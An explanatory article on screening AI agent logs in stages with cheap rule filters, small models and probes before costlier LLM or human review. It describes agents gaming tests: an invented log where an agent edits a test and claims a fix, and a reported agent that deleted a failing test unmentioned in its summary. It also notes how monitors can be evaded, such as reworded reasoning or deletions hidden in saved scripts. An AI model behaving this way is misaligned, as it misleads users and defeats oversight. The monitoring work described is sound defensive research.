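# Cheap filters and costly review: how AI agent logs are screened in stages

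## Agent logs, staged review and the measures used to judge it

An AI agent is a large language model (LLM) that works through a task in a loop. After getting an instruction, it runs a command or edits a file, takes in the result and picks the next action, sometimes for days with little human help. The software around the model records all of this in a log. The finished work often doesn't show whether the agent cheated on the task or deleted something it should have left alone, so reviewers have to check the log.

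Staged review is a way of searching logs that are too long to read. A cheap filter first scans everything. The filter can be a list of keywords, a set of regular expressions (patterns that match text of a given form) or a small language model. A more expensive reviewer, either a stronger LLM or a person, then checks whatever the filter flags. One reason to search logs is to catch cheating on tests. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, a post by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes AI tools that the center built to find agents cheating in its evaluations.

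### What a log contains

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, describes agent logs as semi-structured. Part of each entry has a fixed form, such as the model's name or the link between one call and the call that triggered it. The rest is free text that differs with every task. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the UK AI Security Institute and several other testing bodies, sorts the contents by origin: model inputs (instructions, user messages), model outputs (replies, reasoning text, tool calls), responses from the environment (terminal output, error messages), and metadata such as timestamps and token counts. A token is the unit of text that language models process, about three-quarters of an English word.

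Here is an invented excerpt from a coding agent's log, without the metadata. The instruction was: "The test for due dates fails. Fix the bug in invoice.py so that all tests pass."

| Step | Reasoning text | Tool call | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | See which test fails. | `pytest` | 1 failed, 41 passed. Expected 2026-03-02, got 2026-03-03. |
| 2 | Look at the date code. | `cat invoice.py` | 212 lines of code |
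| 3 | The function adds one day too many. Remove it. | edit `invoice.py`, line 88 | File saved |
| 4 | Check. | `pytest` | 3 failed, 39 passed |
| 5 | Other functions rely on the extra day. Quicker to restore the file and change the date the test expects. | `git checkout invoice.py`, then edit `tests/test_invoice.py` | File saved |
| 6 | All green. Report that the bug is fixed. | `pytest` | 42 passed |

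A trajectory is the whole record of a run like this, from the instruction to the last output. A segment is the piece that a filter scores and passes on, either one step or a window of several. In step 5, the agent alters the test and leaves the bug in place. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means passing a check without doing the intended work. A check on the final result would find 42 passing tests.

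How much a reviewer can learn from step 5 depends on what the logging software recorded. Wang and colleagues treat reasoning text and permission information as separate items that a logging tool may or may not record. Without the reasoning text, the reviewer sees only an edit to a test file, which programmers often make for legitimate reasons. If the log omits permissions, the reviewer may also be unable to tell whether the agent was allowed to edit the tests.

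A six-step log takes a minute to read, but real runs can be far longer. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, examined one run in which an agent had to do a machine-learning research project and write it up. The run produced almost 13 million tokens. The lead agent made some 554 tool calls and started 79 sub-agents, which generated 89% of the text. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 650 hours, or sixteen working weeks, to read it all. The reader would also need subject knowledge and have to connect events that are far apart in the log. Pilditch and colleagues add that reviewers' time cannot keep up with the volume of transcripts and the pace of new models.

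Many short runs also add up to a lot of text. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), a public comparison of agents, covers 21,730 runs and 2.5 billion tokens of model calls. The runs cost about $40,000 in total, or less than two dollars each, so ten minutes of a skilled person's time would cost more than the average run. Kapoor and colleagues used an LLM to help inspect the logs of four of their nine benchmarks. They found agents that looked up a benchmark's answers online instead of solving the task, and agents that booked flights with the wrong credit card. Dubois and colleagues advise reading a sample of transcripts in full, but call reading all of them impractical for large collections.

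### Clear, escalate or confirm

A review stage can clear, escalate or confirm a segment. Clearing a segment means letting it go with no further review. Escalating it means sending it to the next, costlier stage. Confirming it means giving a final verdict that it shows a problem and raising an alert. A cascade is a series of stages in which each stage after the first reads only the segments that the previous one escalated.

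Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) tested a cascade in *StepShield*, a benchmark for monitors of coding agents. The first stage uses 847 regular expressions to give each step a confidence score between 0 and 1. It clears steps scoring 0.40 or below as harmless, confirms those scoring 0.80 or above as violations, and escalates the rest to an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to decide whether the text shows a given kind of misbehaviour. The judge read 25.8% of the steps. When the first stage can confirm violations, nobody checks its false alarms before they go out. A more cautious design lets the filter only clear or escalate steps.

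Review can happen after the agent has finished, or before each action executes, while the agent waits. A reviewer working after the fact has the whole trajectory and no deadline, and can throw out a test score or tell the owner of a damaged database what happened, but can't undo the damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a check that runs before actions execute in the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Some actions, such as reading a file, skip the check. For the rest, a first stage outputs a single yes-or-no token and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. Only if it flags the action does a second stage reason about the case at length and decide. When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal with the reason and tries another approach. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over.

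Checks before execution and later review both provide evidence about filters, but error rates from one don't transfer cleanly to the other. A check before execution can draw only on the steps so far and the proposed command, whose effects aren't yet known. Timing also matters for these checks in a way it doesn't for later review. Felicia and colleagues compare an alert at step 8 of a run, which leaves time to intervene, with one at step 48, which is useful only for the post-mortem. The number of bad runs a monitor eventually flags doesn't reflect this difference.

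### Four measures and a running example

Suppose a company's agents produce 1,000,000 segments a day and 100 of them show real problems. A filter reads them all and flags some for escalation. Every segment then falls into one of four cells:

| | Real problem | Harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Filter flags it | 90 | 99,990 | 100,080 |
| Filter clears it | 10 | 899,910 | 899,920 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

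The base rate is the share of all segments that are real problems, here 100 in a million, or 0.01%. Recall is the share of real problems that the filter catches, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The 10% it misses is the false-negative rate. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless segments that the filter flags, here 99,990 of 999,900, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged segments that are real problems, here 90 of 100,080, or about 0.09%.

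Recall and the false-positive rate each stay within one column of the table, so a tester can measure them on any collection of known good and bad segments, mixed in any proportion. Precision runs along a row and mixes the columns, which is why it depends on the base rate. Write b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate. Out of N segments, bN are real problems and the filter flags rbN of them. The other (1 − b)N are harmless and it flags f(1 − b)N of those. Divide the real flags by all flags and N cancels:

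precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

This is Bayes' rule, which converts the probability of a flag given a problem into the probability of a problem given a flag. With the numbers above, that probability is 0.00009 / (0.00009 + 0.09999), or about 0.0009.

The denominator is the escalation rate, the share of all segments that the filter passes on, here about 10%. Precision therefore equals the base rate multiplied by recall and divided by the escalation rate. Real problems are nine times as common among the escalated segments as in the full set, but they still make up only 0.09% of what is escalated. Catching all 100 problems would raise precision only to 0.10%, while halving the false-positive rate would double precision.

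The example's round numbers are close to those of a working filter. Anthropic ran the first stage of its check on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees' agents and measured a false-positive rate of 8.5%. That stage missed 6.6% of real dangerous actions in a set of only 52. The example's base rate of 0.01% is an assumption, and it matters more than either error rate.

The StepShield results show how precision changes with the share of bad trajectories. Felicia and colleagues tested their monitors on equal numbers of bad and clean trajectories, then recalculated precision for a collection in which 8.1% are bad. The table below adds the 0.01% share used in the running example. It assumes that the measured per-trajectory rates stay fixed, so the last column illustrates the arithmetic and does not predict how a real system would perform.

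| Monitor in StepShield | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 50% bad | At 8.1% bad | At 0.01% bad |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LLM judge | 95.4% | 5.6% | 94% | 60% | 0.17% |
| 847 regular expressions | 86.1% | 77.8% | 53% | 8.9% | 0.011% |

A judge that scores very well on a balanced test would still be wrong in more than 99 of 100 alerts if problems were as rare as in the example. The 8.1% does not reflect ordinary use either, because Felicia and colleagues chose that proportion when they built their test collection.

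### Axelsson's argument and the difference between a filter and an alarm

The argument is older than AI agents. Stefan Axelsson, a computer scientist then at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, made it about intrusion detection, the automatic search for break-ins in computers' records of their own activity. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) imagined a site with a few dozen users whose machines write 1,000,000 audit records a day. Two intrusions a day each touch about ten records, so the base rate is 20 in a million. If a detector flags all of those records (100% recall) and raises a false alarm on only one in 100,000 harmless records, a third of its alarms will still be false. At one false alarm per 1,000 harmless records, about 2% of alarms are real. The base-rate fallacy is judging a detector by its accuracy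 while ignoring how rare its target is.

Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits a detector's usefulness more than its ability to recognise intrusions does. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, the longer journal version published in 2000, compared published test results with the false-alarm rate a useful detector needs. Several detectors had rates ten to a thousand times too high, while a few came close to the required rate.

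The weak spot is the base rate, which Axelsson conceded was a guess. The choice of ten records per event was also a guess. Agent logs have the same problem. The 100 bad segments in the running example could be 100 separate incidents or twenty incidents of five segments each. In the second case, flagging any one of the five segments may be enough to find the whole incident.

If the filter's flags went straight to people as alarms, the day's 100,080 flags would keep more than 200 people busy for a full shift, at one minute per flag. With 0.09% precision, each person would look at about 1,100 flags for every real problem, and would probably stop looking properly long before seeing that many. Axelsson knew of no experiments on this in computer security and relied on studies of operators in power stations, mills and ships. These suggested that most operators stop trusting a device well before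 half of its alarms are false.

Newer evidence comes from coding agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. The company also had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session that included, partway through, a request to run a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the request came early in the session and about 5% when it came after fifty or more others. The testers were not working on their own code, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing such requests with its automatic check. A permission request also isn't quite an alarm, but the fall in refusals within a session is what we would expect from Axelsson's argument. The automatic check blocked dangerous commands at the same rate however long the session had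 run.

A filter can be useful even when only 0.09% of its flags are correct, largely because the next reader is usually an LLM, and a false flag leads to one more model call without losing anyone's trust. If the second stage of a check before execution repeats the mistake, Anthropic estimates that the agent will need only one retry. The filter still removes nine-tenths of the material while keeping nine-tenths of the problems. To work as an alarm by itself, with the same recall and half of its alerts correct, it would need a false-positive rate of about 0.009%, roughly 1,100 times lower than its current rate.

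A filter's misses are more serious because nobody reviews a cleared segment again unless someone samples the cleared segments. The ten problems that the filter let through are among 899,920 cleared segments, or about one in 90,000.

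## Keyword and pattern rules for test edits and destructive commands

Rule-based filters use almost no computing power, less than any other kind, and give the same result every time. A programmer decides in advance which words, file names or commands reviewers should look at more closely, and a simple program searches every segment for them. But a command or file name rarely shows whether the user wanted the action, and much of the work in building good rules goes into handling that problem.

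### From log entry to flag

Most rule filters extract the tool calls from the log, normalise them (rewrite equivalent forms into one standard form), match them against patterns, and then assign a severity to each match.

Extraction matters because a log mixes text that changes something, such as a command, with text that changes nothing, such as a file the agent opened. Inspect Scout, an open-source program for searching transcripts that UK AISI (the UK AI Security Institute) built with Meridian Labs, includes a pattern scanner. According to Meridian Labs' *Grep Scanner*, a user can apply it to the agent's messages, tool events or both. Tool events include the result of a call as well as its arguments, so searching them for `rm -rf` would also return runs in which the agent only opened a manual that mentions the command. By default, the scanner ignores case and matches inside longer words.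 A sample search in UK AISI's documentation looks for "password", "secret" and "token". It would also flag "secretary" and any remark about token limits. Whole-word matching would exclude "secretary" but still flag the remarks about token limits.

*destructive_command_guard 0.5.6* (Emanuel and Gordon, 2026) documents a filter that blocks destructive commands before a coding agent runs them. The filter normalises harmless variations by stripping the folder from a program's name, so that `/usr/bin/git reset --hard` becomes `git reset --hard`, but it leaves folders in the arguments alone. It then looks for short strings such as "git" and "rm" and lets through every command that contains none of them. Emanuel and Gordon estimate that this lets through more than 99% of non-destructive commands before any slower matching starts.

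A rule can match raw text, file paths or a parsed command, which is one that a program has split into its parts the way the computer will. OpenAI's *Rules*, a documentation page for the company's coding agent Codex, describes rules that match parsed commands. Each rule lists words, such as `gh`, `pr`, `view`, and applies to any command that starts with exactly those words. When an agent joins simple commands on one line, as in `git add . && rm -rf /`, Codex splits the line and checks each command separately. It checks a line with variables, wildcards, redirection or loops as a whole. Whoever writes a rule can attach examples that should and should not match, and Codex checks them when it loads the rule.

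Severity determines how a filter handles a command. Codex has three levels (allow, ask the user, forbid) and applies the strictest rule that matches. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a checker for shell commands, instead computes a weighted sum of scores for the kind of operation, the paths it touches, its resemblance to known risky patterns and the structure of its syntax. It allows commands below a lower threshold and blocks those above an upper one. Commands in between go to an LLM judge, unless one piece of evidence is strong enough to block them. A filter for log review can similarly use severity to decide which segments to escalate and which of those to review first.

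Rules work best on text with fixed wording. Meridian Labs' *Examples* includes a scanner that finds missing programs by searching tool output for "command not found", a phrase that the shell, the program that runs typed commands, prints in the same form each time. A language model's prose is much more varied. Dubois and colleagues searched for refusals with the keywords "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" and found a few, but then read transcripts in which agents clearly refused without using any of those words. The wording of refusals also differed between generations of models. In the invoice log above, the agent's reasoning before it altered the test contains no word like "cheat" or "hack". Rules about what the agent did are safer, and they can describe test edits and destructive commands fairly well.

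### Edits to test files

Programmers name test files by convention, which makes a path rule easy to write. These three patterns cover common layouts in Python and Go:

| Pattern | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `\btests?/` | a folder called "test" or "tests" | `tests/data/dates.json` |
| `\btest_\w+\.py$` | a Python file whose name starts with "test_" | `test_invoice.py` |
| `_test\.go$` | a Go file whose name ends in "_test" | `resume_test.go` |

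The filter checks the path of each file edit and flags the step if the path matches any pattern. In the invoice log, it would flag only step 5, where the agent changed `tests/test_invoice.py`.

A path rule can miss an edit if a command changes the file indirectly, because the path may never appear in the log. Comparing hashes avoids this problem. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and changing a single character gives a different one. The filter records the hash of every test file before the run, computes the hashes again afterwards, and flags any file that has changed or disappeared. The comparison doesn't show which step changed the file, though, and it misses any edit that the agent undid before the end of the run.

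That last property is useful in the invoice run. The agent edited `invoice.py` in step 3 and restored it in step 5, so comparing the whole project before and after shows only one changed file, the test, even though the user had asked for a fix in `invoice.py`. A rule could therefore give a higher severity to runs that change only tests, although some legitimate jobs do that too.

Ordinary requests to update tests are the main source of false positives. Suppose the user had changed the date format and asked the agent to update the tests to match. The path rule and the hash rule would both flag the run because test files did change, but nobody would need to review the edit. Exempting runs whose instructions mention tests wouldn't help, because the instruction in the invoice example mentions them twice ("The test for due dates fails" and "so that all tests pass"), and the exemption would clear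 a run that the rules are meant to catch.

Legitimate test edits are common. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) covers 114,134 merged pull requests (sets of changes that developers had reviewed and accepted) in 391 Java projects. Of those with signs of a coding agent's involvement, 60.1% changed test code, about the same as the 59.4% for the others. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor and colleagues, 2026) reports test changes in 49.6% of agents' code-changing pull requests in Java and Python. If a rule flags 60% of all runs, the rate of bad runs among those flagged can be at most 1.7 times the overall rate, even if the rule catches every bad run. In the running example of a million segments, the filter flags 10%, and the rate among flagged segments is nine times the overall rate.

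Grading the edits by severity would narrow this down. Milanese and colleagues found that pull requests with agent involvement add tests more often than human pull requests of the same size in the same project, but modify and delete them less often. The odds of a deletion were between 0.51 and 0.77 times the human odds, depending on the type of change. A rule could therefore assign low severity to new tests, medium to modified tests and high to deleted tests. A rule that escalated only deletions would miss the invoice agent, which modified a test.

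Even a deleted test can be hard to spot among legitimate edits. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study from the research lab Transluce, describes an agent converting a project's integration tests (tests of several parts working together) to a new way of saving work. One test in `resume_test.go` kept failing. The agent removed it, noted the removal in its reasoning, and told the user "Integration Tests Converted", with a tick. In the part of its summary that Zhang quotes, the agent listed 16 converted tests in that file but didn't mention the one it had removed.

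The path rule would flag this run, but it would also flag every honest conversion, since the job was to edit test files. Counting tests gives a more specific signal. Go test functions start with `func Test`, so a program can count those lines before and after the run and flag a drop. A drop still isn't proof, because a conversion may make some tests obsolete. The case was serious because the final message didn't match the deletion, and finding that mismatch requires a reviewer who has both. Zhang's team used LLM judges on 8,600 real coding sessions. Among the 4,788 public sessions they scored for misleading claims of success, the judge rated 1.8% as severe, compared with 0.1% of Transluce's own sessions.

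In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared a test-edit rule with two other ways to detect cheating. They gave agents 154 hard programming-contest problems, each in a folder containing a solution file to fill in, a file of test cases and a script, `test.py`, that ran them. The agents could edit everything in the folder. The test-edit rule flagged any change to the test cases or `test.py`. The second detector ran the solution on held-out tests that the agent never had access to. The third was an LLM judge that received the problem and the final solution. People then reviewed the flagged cases.

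For three commercial agents, the published percentages work out at 13 runs that hardcoded answers (wrote the expected outputs into the solution) and one that modified a test file. Hardcoding leaves the test files alone, so edit detection could catch only the modification. Google's Gemini CLI made that modification and also deleted the test script in five or six runs (the paper gives both numbers). Each deletion came after a correct solution had passed, and Gabor and colleagues attribute the deletions to training that taught the model to clean up its own files. Even the modification is debatable. The agent's reasoning mentioned a problem with how the script handled input and output. The edit also removed a time limit, but the solution passed the original script, so none of the rule's flags on these agents led to a wrong solution.

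The LLM judge did much better. With GPT-5 as the judge, Gabor and colleagues counted one false positive and no known misses on the 145 problems with sound tests. Over all problems, including nine whose tests rejected some valid answers, it missed 16.7% of the reward hacking and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. The judge received only the problem and the solution, so it couldn't detect an edited test script. Held-out tests exposed most hardcoding but passed three of Claude Code's shortcuts that didn't solve the general problem. They also failed four honest solutions, three because they were too slow and one because it missed an unusual case. Gabor and colleagues still suggest running held-out tests first to reduce the number of judge calls.

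These counts are small, and they would leave out any hack that escaped every detector, because the reviewers read only 27 problems. The recall of a test-edit rule also depends on how agents cheat in each setting. Gabor and colleagues note that agents modified test cases far more often in *ImpossibleBench*, a benchmark whose tests are deliberately wrong.

### Destructive commands

A rule for destructive commands starts from a list of operations that are hard to undo. Three of the patterns that Emanuel and Gordon use are:

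| Pattern | What it matches |
|---|---|
| `git\s+reset\s+--hard` | throwing away all uncommitted changes |
| `git\s+push\s+.*--force(?![-a-z])` | overwriting the shared copy of a project's history |
| `rm\s+-[a-zA-Z]*[rR][a-zA-Z]*f[a-zA-Z]*` | deleting a folder and everything in it without asking |

In these patterns, `\s+` stands for one or more spaces, and square brackets list the characters allowed in one position. `(?![-a-z])` rejects the match if a hyphen or lower-case letter follows. This excludes `--force-with-lease`, which is safer because it overwrites the shared copy only if nobody else has changed it in the meantime. Other patterns cover the same options in a different order or written out in full.

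The filter checks a list of 34 safe patterns before its 16 destructive ones. For instance, `git checkout -b`, which creates a new branch, matches a safe pattern, so the filter never reaches the destructive pattern for `git checkout -- file.txt`, which discards changes to a file. If neither list matches, the command runs.

The risk of a command can depend heavily on its path. `rm -rf ./build` is usually harmless because the next build recreates the files, but `rm -rf ./src` could destroy a week's work. Emanuel and Gordon's filter blocks both because it permits recursive deletion only in temporary folders, though users can add the exact build command to an allowlist, with a reason. CARE takes the path into account when scoring every command. Reading the system file `/etc/os-release` gets a low score, while adding a line to `/etc/profile`, which runs when a user logs in, gets a high one.

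Commands that are mentioned but not run cause a different kind of false positive. An agent writing a guide to Git may put `git reset --hard` in a text file, or search for the phrase with `grep`. Plain text matching flags both. To avoid this, Emanuel and Gordon's program labels each part of a command line as something that will run, something that another program will run (as in `bash -c "git reset --hard"`), or data. It skips comments and literal strings.

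The filter can miss a deletion that the agent isn't trying to hide, because the agent used a software library instead of a shell command. In Python, `shutil.rmtree("build")` deletes the build folder but contains neither "rm -rf" nor "git". Programmers use this call routinely, partly because it also works on Windows. The filter has extra patterns for such calls when the Python code is part of the command line. But if the agent saved the code as `cleanup.py` ten steps earlier and now runs `python cleanup.py`, the command contains nothing to match. A filter that scores one step at a time would miss the deletion unless it flagged the earlier step, when the agent wrote the file.

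Filters also need a policy for commands that they can't analyse. Emanuel and Gordon's filter allows a command by default if the analysis fails or takes longer than 200 milliseconds, because they consider blocking legitimate work more disruptive than missing a dangerous command. CARE blocks commands that it can't parse if they contain risky words. A filter that processes logs after the run has no such deadline and can escalate whatever it fails to parse.

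Liu and colleagues tested CARE on a balanced set of dangerous and harmless commands. Its F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was 85.64%, with a false-positive rate of 0.91%, while simpler rule sets scored at most 72.62%. On a balanced set, this implies a recall of about 76%, so CARE missed roughly one dangerous command in four. The LLM judge added very little, since the rules alone scored 84.99%. This may be partly because CARE receives the command and some information about folders but not the user's request, so it cannot check whether the user asked for the deletion. A filter that only escalates could use a lower threshold, which would raise recall but produce more false positives.

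Rules that interrupt people tend not to last if they are too broad. *core* (iceweasel-oai, 2025), a change to the Codex source code, added a check that asks the user before running certain commands. It deliberately started with every form of `git reset`, not only the destructive one. Less than five months later, *Remove git commands from dangerous command checks* (McKinney, 2026) removed the Git rules because they were blocking ordinary work such as `git push --force-with-lease`, but left the rules for `rm` in place. Emanuel and Gordon solved the same problem with a more precise pattern. The broad rules might have lasted in a filter that passes its matches to an LLM instead of interrupting the user.

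### Rules on text and rules on effects

Path and command patterns are text rules, which match what the agent wrote. Hash comparisons and test counts are effect rules, which compare the files before and after the agent acts. The cases above show where each kind of rule fails.

| Case | Text rule | Effect rule | What a reviewer needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| User asked for a test update | Flags it | Flags it | What the user asked for |
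| `rm -rf ./build` | Flags it unless the folder is on an allowlist | Flags it unless the rule ignores generated files | Whether the agent can recreate the files |
| Guide that quotes `git reset --hard` | Flags it, unless the filter separates commands from data | No flag | Whether the command ran |
| `shutil.rmtree` in a saved script | Flags it only with a pattern for that call, in the step that wrote the script | Flags the missing files | Which files went missing |
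| Failing test deleted during a conversion | Flags it along with all the legitimate edits | Flags a drop in the number of tests | Whether the final message mentioned it |

Effect rules do better in this table, but someone has to decide what the snapshot covers and take it before the run. A snapshot of the project folder won't show that the agent emptied a database on another machine. For code, Git already provides much of the snapshot, since it stores a hash of every committed file. Anthropic relies on version control in Claude Code's automatic check, which lets the agent edit files inside the project without review because the user can inspect the changes later. That check would have allowed the invoice agent's test edit. Effect rules also can't prevent a deletion, because they fire only after the effect exists.

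It makes sense to combine file checks with text patterns, since a change in the files can pick out the run and text patterns can then locate the step. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a similar arrangement for the company's own staff. Security software on their computers raises an alert when, for example, an agent starts an unusual process or changes a file. The alert records what happened but not why. An AI agent then reviews the Codex logs, including the original request, the tool calls and the approvals, and passes its analysis to the security team.

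Sometimes a command's text and effect are clear, but it is unclear whether the user permitted it. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by a name pattern and deleted them, but the user may have meant only the local copies. Rules can flag such a deletion, but a reviewer has to interpret the request.

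### StepShield and the case against rules

Felicia and colleagues, whose StepShield benchmark has the 847 regular expressions, judge pattern rules most harshly. They conclude that pattern-based monitors as a class are unsuited to real-time oversight.

Their data consist of 9,429 runs by coding agents, averaging 12.7 steps. Language models wrote the runs from 127 incident patterns, which the researchers drew from their own experience with deployed agents and from public records. The incidents fall into six groups: data theft, unauthorised permissions, misuse of computing resources, tampering with software dependencies, destruction, and hidden means of later access. Each bad run has a label marking the step where it goes wrong and a clean counterpart with the same task. The main results come from 108 bad and 108 clean runs based on incident patterns the researchers had not used while developing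 the rules.

The 847 expressions come from public security catalogues. Many of them probably match code that a security reviewer would want to look at but that is also common in normal work. Felicia and colleagues also tested a filter with 23 categories of constraint, such as a ban on writing files outside the agent's workspace. It caught 26 of 108 bad runs (24.1%) and flagged 27 of 108 clean ones (25.0%). It caught nothing in two of the six groups.

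| Filter | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision if 8.1% of runs are bad | Early Intervention Rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 847 regular expressions | 86.1% | 77.8% | 8.9% | 0.23 |
| 23 constraint categories | 24.1% | 25.0% | 7.8% | 0.08 |
| LLM judge | 95.4% | 5.6% | 60% | 0.89 |

When 8.1% of runs are bad, a flag from either set of rules hardly changes the probability of a problem.

StepShield measures timing with the Early Intervention Rate, the share of flagged bad runs in which the filter's first flag falls on the first bad step or one of the three steps after it. A run first flagged before its first bad step counts as a miss, because the agent hasn't done anything wrong yet. Flagging each run at a random step would score 0.24, so the regular expressions did no better than chance. On average, their first flag came five steps too early.

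This is a serious failing in a check that stops the agent, because it would have halted most clean runs, and most bad runs before anything bad had happened. But the conclusion is broader than the evidence supports. Felicia and colleagues tested only two rule sets, one of them very broad, on runs that language models had written to order and that are tidier than real logs. CARE's much narrower rules wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of harmless commands. If the errors were independent, that rate would still cause false alarms in about 11% of clean runs of 13 commands, which is high for an alarm but far below 77.8%.

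The other reply is that a rule that is useless as an alarm can still select segments for a better reviewer. Meridian Labs argues this in the Inspect Scout documentation, which says that a keyword scanner produces more false positives than an LLM but is "dramatically cheaper", and that its matches can serve as input to an LLM scanner. StepShield's numbers only weakly support this reply at the level of whole runs. If only flagged runs went to an LLM, it would review about 22% fewer runs but miss 14% of the bad ones. Dropping 22% of runs at random would miss 22% of the bad ones, so the rules do only slightly better than random selection. The constraint filter would do no better than random selection.

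Routing single steps looks more promising, because 77.8% is the chance of at least one false flag in a clean run. If false flags fell independently over 13 steps, the rules would be flagging about 11% of harmless steps, which is close to the 10% in the running example, where the filter was useful. The rate would be higher if false flags clustered in certain runs. StepShield doesn't establish how often the rules flag the bad step itself, because its protocol records only the first flag in each run. With so many false flags, the first often falls on a harmless step before the bad step. The poor timing score could therefore mean that the rules fail to match the bad step, or that they had already matched something harmless. The difference is crucial for routing, because a router passes on every flagged step. Telling the two apart would require a record of all the flags.

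The false-positive rate also varied with the data. The same 847 expressions flagged 18.6% of clean runs from the incident patterns that the researchers had used to develop the rules, but 77.8% of clean runs from new patterns. The LLM judge's rate fell from 36.4% to 5.6%. Felicia and colleagues explain that the development set happened to contain clean runs that were easy for the rules and hard for the judge. A comparison on that set alone would suggest that the rules raise about half as many false alarms as the judge, but on new patterns they raised about fourteen times as many. A team that writes rules from its own past logs runs the same risk and should test them on projects that the rule writers have never worked with.

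## Small models as filters

A small model can replace hand-written rules that list suspicious words and commands. A programmer collects examples of bad and harmless segments and trains the model to score every new segment. The filter escalates any segment that scores above a threshold.

Researchers often summarise such a model by its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen bad example higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For a filter, recall at a fixed false-positive rate is usually more informative, because two models with similar AUCs can differ a lot at the threshold used in practice.

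Four kinds of small model are cheap enough to run on every segment:

| Filter | Where the score comes from | Work per log |
|---|---|---|
| Small encoder with a linear classifier | A model with millions of parameters turns the text into a list of numbers, and the classifier takes a weighted sum of them | One pass through a tiny model |
| Linear probe | A weighted sum of numbers that the agent's own model computed while it was writing | Almost none, since that model has already run |
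| Small or partly retrained language model | A language model labels the text | One pass through a small model, or through the retrained layers of a large one |
| Next-event anomaly score | A table of how often each action follows each other action | One lookup per step |

### An encoder trained on reward hacking

An encoder is a neural network that turns a text into a fixed-length list of numbers, called an embedding. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained an encoder with 14 million parameters on a laptop in 15 hours. It turns a whole trajectory into 128 numbers, and a linear classifier uses them to estimate the probability that the agent hacked the task.

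The trajectories came from *Terminal Wrench*, a collection that Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) built from command-line tasks with automatic checks that an agent could pass without doing the work. They told three leading models to look for ways to do this, which produced 3,632 hacks, and added 2,352 honest runs without that instruction. They also used GPT-5.4 as an LLM judge to rate how suspicious each run was. It rated the hacks in three versions: complete, with the reasoning reworded to remove mentions of hacking, and with the agent's commentary deleted. This table gives recall at a 5% false-positive rate.

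| Version of the hacks | Judge AUC | Judge recall | Encoder AUC | Encoder recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Complete | 0.968 | 82% | – | – |
| Reasoning reworded | 0.947 | 62% | 0.947 | 83% |
| Commands and outputs only | 0.917 | 44% | 0.62 | 9% |
| Commands and outputs only, encoder trained on such logs | – | – | 0.76 | 23% |

In the running example of a million segments a day, a filter with 83% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would escalate about 50,000 segments instead of 100,000, and miss 17 problems instead of 10.

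The judge's and the encoder's scores in the table come from different sets of runs. When Belenky and colleagues tested both on the same 442 runs with reworded reasoning, the encoder had 91% recall and the judge 71%. But the encoder had an advantage because its training data came from the same collection and the same three agent models, while the judge had only a prompt.

Belenky and colleagues estimate that the judge costs about one cent per run and the encoder about a ten-thousandth of that. They say the estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way, and it compares the judge's list price with the cost of the encoder's electricity alone. Even if the encoder cost ten times the estimate, scoring a million runs would cost about $10 with the encoder and $10,000 with the judge.

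The bottom rows of the table suggest that the encoder relies mostly on what the agent writes about its actions and much less on the actions themselves. In step 5 of the invoice log, for example, the giveaway is the remark that changing the expected date would be "quicker". The commands-only encoder, trained without the reasoning, still found some signal. The hacks it caught often included commands that inspected the checking script, while those it missed looked like ordinary file browsing. But it added little to the full encoder. In a sample of 167 hacks and 333 other runs, the full encoder caught 143 hacks. Adding the commands-only encoder caught seven more but raised 43 additional false alarms.

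Part of the drop may have another cause. A language model had reworded the reasoning in every hack in the encoder's data, while the honest runs kept the agents' own words. The encoder may have learned to recognise the rewording, which disappears when the reasoning is removed. Rewording the honest runs in the same way would test this. The judge's 44% has a related problem, because Bercovich and colleagues removed the reasoning from the hacks but not from the honest runs. Under either explanation, a team whose logs leave out reasoning text shouldn't expect recall near 83% from this encoder.

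### Probes on the agent's own activations

While a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a list of several thousand numbers for every token. These numbers are its activations. A linear probe turns the activations at one token into a score:

s = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and adds b. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) then converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only w and b, not the language model.

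A probe needs very little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, gives the example of a probe that reads 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each and needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate language model with 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, needs about 8 billion operations per token, or 21,000 times as many.

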